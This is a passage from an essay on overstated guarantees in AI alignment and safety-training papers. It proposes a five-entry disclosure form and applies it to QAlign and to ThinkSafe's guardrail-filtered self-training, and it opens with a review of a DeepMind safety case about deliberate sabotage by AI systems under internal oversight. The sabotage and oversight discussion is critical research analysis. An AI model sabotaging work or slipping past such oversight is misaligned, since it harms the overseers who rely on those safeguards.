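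The safety case also did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers adopted their own definition of severe harm, such as losses above $1 billion from one incident, and used it to question the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing such harm. Of their two counterexamples, only a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 exceeds that threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. The other, a trading error in 2012, cost Knight Capital about $460 million. Both were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage under oversight.

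The review took six people about one day a week for three months, with little input from DeepMind. They judged the safety case by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or published it only as research. Some of their criticisms would matter less if it was only research. The difference between the diagram and the text would matter either way, because readers often see a diagram on its own.

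### Five entries

Authors of a sampler theorem rarely need a full safety case, but they could borrow its main idea and list what their claim depends on. A short form with five entries would cover the points where readers are most likely to go wrong:

1. **Target.** The exact distribution or property in the theorem, including the base model, the source of the reward and the tilt strength.
2. **Distance and budget.** How close the output gets to the target, by what measure and after how much computation.
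3. **Assumptions.** Everything the proof requires, and whether the tested program meets it.
4. **Premise linking target to intent.** What has to be true for output that follows the target to be what people want.
5. **Evidence for that premise.** What the authors measured, on which responses, and who or what judged them. "None" is an acceptable answer.

Privacy researchers are working on a similar idea. *We Need a Standard* (2025) proposes steps toward a label for differential privacy that draws on expert advice.

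Authors who report numbers in such a form should also explain why they chose them and what they imply. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) cites a study of organizations that use differential privacy, in which some practitioners admitted that their choice of ε was "completely arbitrary". An author could likewise report a precise β that was chosen arbitrarily. The survey by Nanayakkara and colleagues suggests also expressing the number as frequencies. For β = 4 and rewards between 0 and 1, an author could write that if the base model gives a harmful answer 3 times in 100, a wrong reward could raise this to 63 times in 100.

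Different readers may need different explanations of a guarantee. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains the same guarantee separately for two audiences. For a sampler, specialists need the distance measure and the theorem's conditions, while a manager choosing a system mostly needs the last two entries.

### Two claims rewritten

QAlign is a good test of the form because its theorem is correct and its experiments are encouraging. The safety example, *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), presents a method meant to restore the safety training that models can lose when developers train them to reason. A student model writes its own training examples, a guardrail model (Llama-Guard-3-8B) rejects those it classifies as unsafe, and the student trains on the rest.

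Lee and colleagues prove that the student's own accepted responses are the optimal training target. To see in what sense, let p be the student before training, α the share of its responses that the guardrail accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of those accepted responses. For any distribution r that contains only accepted responses,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

The last term is zero only when r = p⁺, so p⁺ is the accepted distribution closest to the original student. If the guardrail accepts 30% of responses, every accepted distribution has a divergence of at least 1.20, and only p⁺ reaches that minimum.

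The theorem ranks targets by how little they change the student, not by how much harm they contain. Suppose 10% of the student's accepted responses are harmful because the guardrail missed them, compared with 1% for another model. The student's accepted responses are still the optimal target under the theorem.

The student gives few acceptable answers to harmful requests, so the method adds an instruction to refuse. The instruction changes the relative probabilities of the accepted responses, so the resulting target is generally no longer the optimal one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, bound the change, and give a condition under which their targets, averaged over all prompts, are still closer to the student than another model's would be.

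| Entry | QAlign | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The base model tilted by a given reward model, with β = 2 in the five-test comparison | The student's own responses, restricted to those that the guardrail accepts |
| Distance and budget | Zero in the limit of unlimited steps; no bound for the 1,024 responses used in that comparison | The theorem ranks targets and does not bound how close training gets to one |
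| Assumptions | The chain can reach every response, which holds; the output is its current response, whereas the tests used a vote | The guardrail accepts some responses to every prompt; no added instruction, whereas the method adds one for harmful requests |
| Premise linking target to intent | The reward model favors what people want, even among responses that only tilting makes common | Responses that the guardrail accepts are harmless |
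| Evidence for that premise | Indirect: 67.1% average accuracy on five test sets, compared with 62.3% for a vote without the reward | Indirect: harmful responses on one test fell from 68.4% to 40.4% for the smallest model |

The test in the last row is HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters. ThinkSafe had a better average safety score than the methods it was compared with. The theorem's target contains no response that the guardrail rejects, but the trained model still gave harmful responses 40.4% of the time. Either training did not reach the target, or the guardrail accepts responses that the test counts as harmful, or both. The test score alone can't show how much each contributed, so to fill in the last entry properly, an author would have people check a sample of the responses the guardrail accepts.

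With these entries, each claim can be narrowed to what the theorem supports.

| Original idea | Narrower sentence |
|---|---|
| With more computation, QAlign gets closer to sampling from the optimal aligned distribution. | With more computation, QAlign gets closer to sampling from the base model reweighted by a given reward model, whose errors it keeps. |
| The student's own safety-filtered responses are the optimal target for safety training. | Among targets made up only of responses that Llama-Guard-3-8B accepts, the student's own accepted responses change the student least. |

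The narrower sentences are a little longer, and neither has a separate disclaimer. They replace "optimal", "aligned" and "safety-filtered" with what those words stand for. The abstract by Lee and colleagues is already partly specific, since it describes the distribution as "filter-accepted" and "KL-optimal". A specialist can work out the rest from these words, but other readers would need to know which filter it was.

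### Attention, expertise and adoption

A carefully worded paper may attract fewer readers. In the trial by Boutron and colleagues, clinicians who read an abstract with spin were 0.77 points more interested in seeing the full article. This is a good reason for conferences to set the rule for everybody, which would protect careful authors who might otherwise lose attention to competitors. Narrow wording can still include an impressive result. "Cut harmful responses from 68% to 40%" is easier to grasp than "KL-optimal", and it shows how many responses are still harmful.

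A paragraph of caveats is probably the wrong way to narrow a claim. Readers in *The Transparency Trap* mostly ignored disclaimers, and caveats can disappear when other people or AI systems summarize a text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read either original texts about artificial sweeteners or versions that had been passed along a chain of AI models. They rated the passed-on versions 0.5 to 1 point more credible on a seven-point scale, even when the original was full of hedges. A limit inside the main claim, such as "responses that Llama-Guard-3-8B accepts", may be harder to drop than a caveat in a later sentence, though the experiment did not test this.

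Spin can affect even expert readers. The clinicians in the trial by Boutron and colleagues were trial authors, investigators and grant reviewers, and spin still affected their ratings. Many experts do know what "aligned" means in a theorem, and the Japanese trial suggests that trained readers can sometimes see past an overstated conclusion.

Specialists also misread details that have nothing to do with spin. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) reports that spin in that same trial made the methods seem more rigorous, but it made them seem less rigorous. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes abstracts rewritten to add spin, but Boutron and colleagues had removed it. Cryptographers believed for years that the OAEP proof covered a stronger attack than it did. The people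 who decide whether to use a sampler in a hospital or a bank may have no training in reinforcement learning, so they would not know the convention.

The most practical objection to cautious wording is that it could slow the adoption of a sampler that does improve accuracy. The privacy surveys give this objection limited support. None of the six descriptions that Cummings and colleagues tested made people significantly more willing to share their data, including the one that called the method the gold standard. They note that an earlier study did find an increase, but its descriptions were longer and it excluded people who repeatedly failed to understand them. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that people were much more willing to share data when the explanation included the strength of the protection, and that willingness fell as the protection became weaker.

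These surveys used hypothetical situations, and deciding whether to share medical records differs greatly from choosing software. Still, the results suggest that specific information can encourage people to use a method that deserves it. Smart and colleagues found that their label alone did not raise trust, but adding a short explanation of how the protection works did. It might therefore also help to follow a narrower claim about a sampler with a sentence on how the method works.

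The harm from strong wording depends on why someone adopts the method. A team that uses QAlign to solve math problems can rely on its measured accuracy, so it loses nothing if the abstract says "reweighted by a given reward model". But if a team chose it for medical advice because "aligned" sounded safe, they would be relying on a reward that may never have been tested on medical advice.
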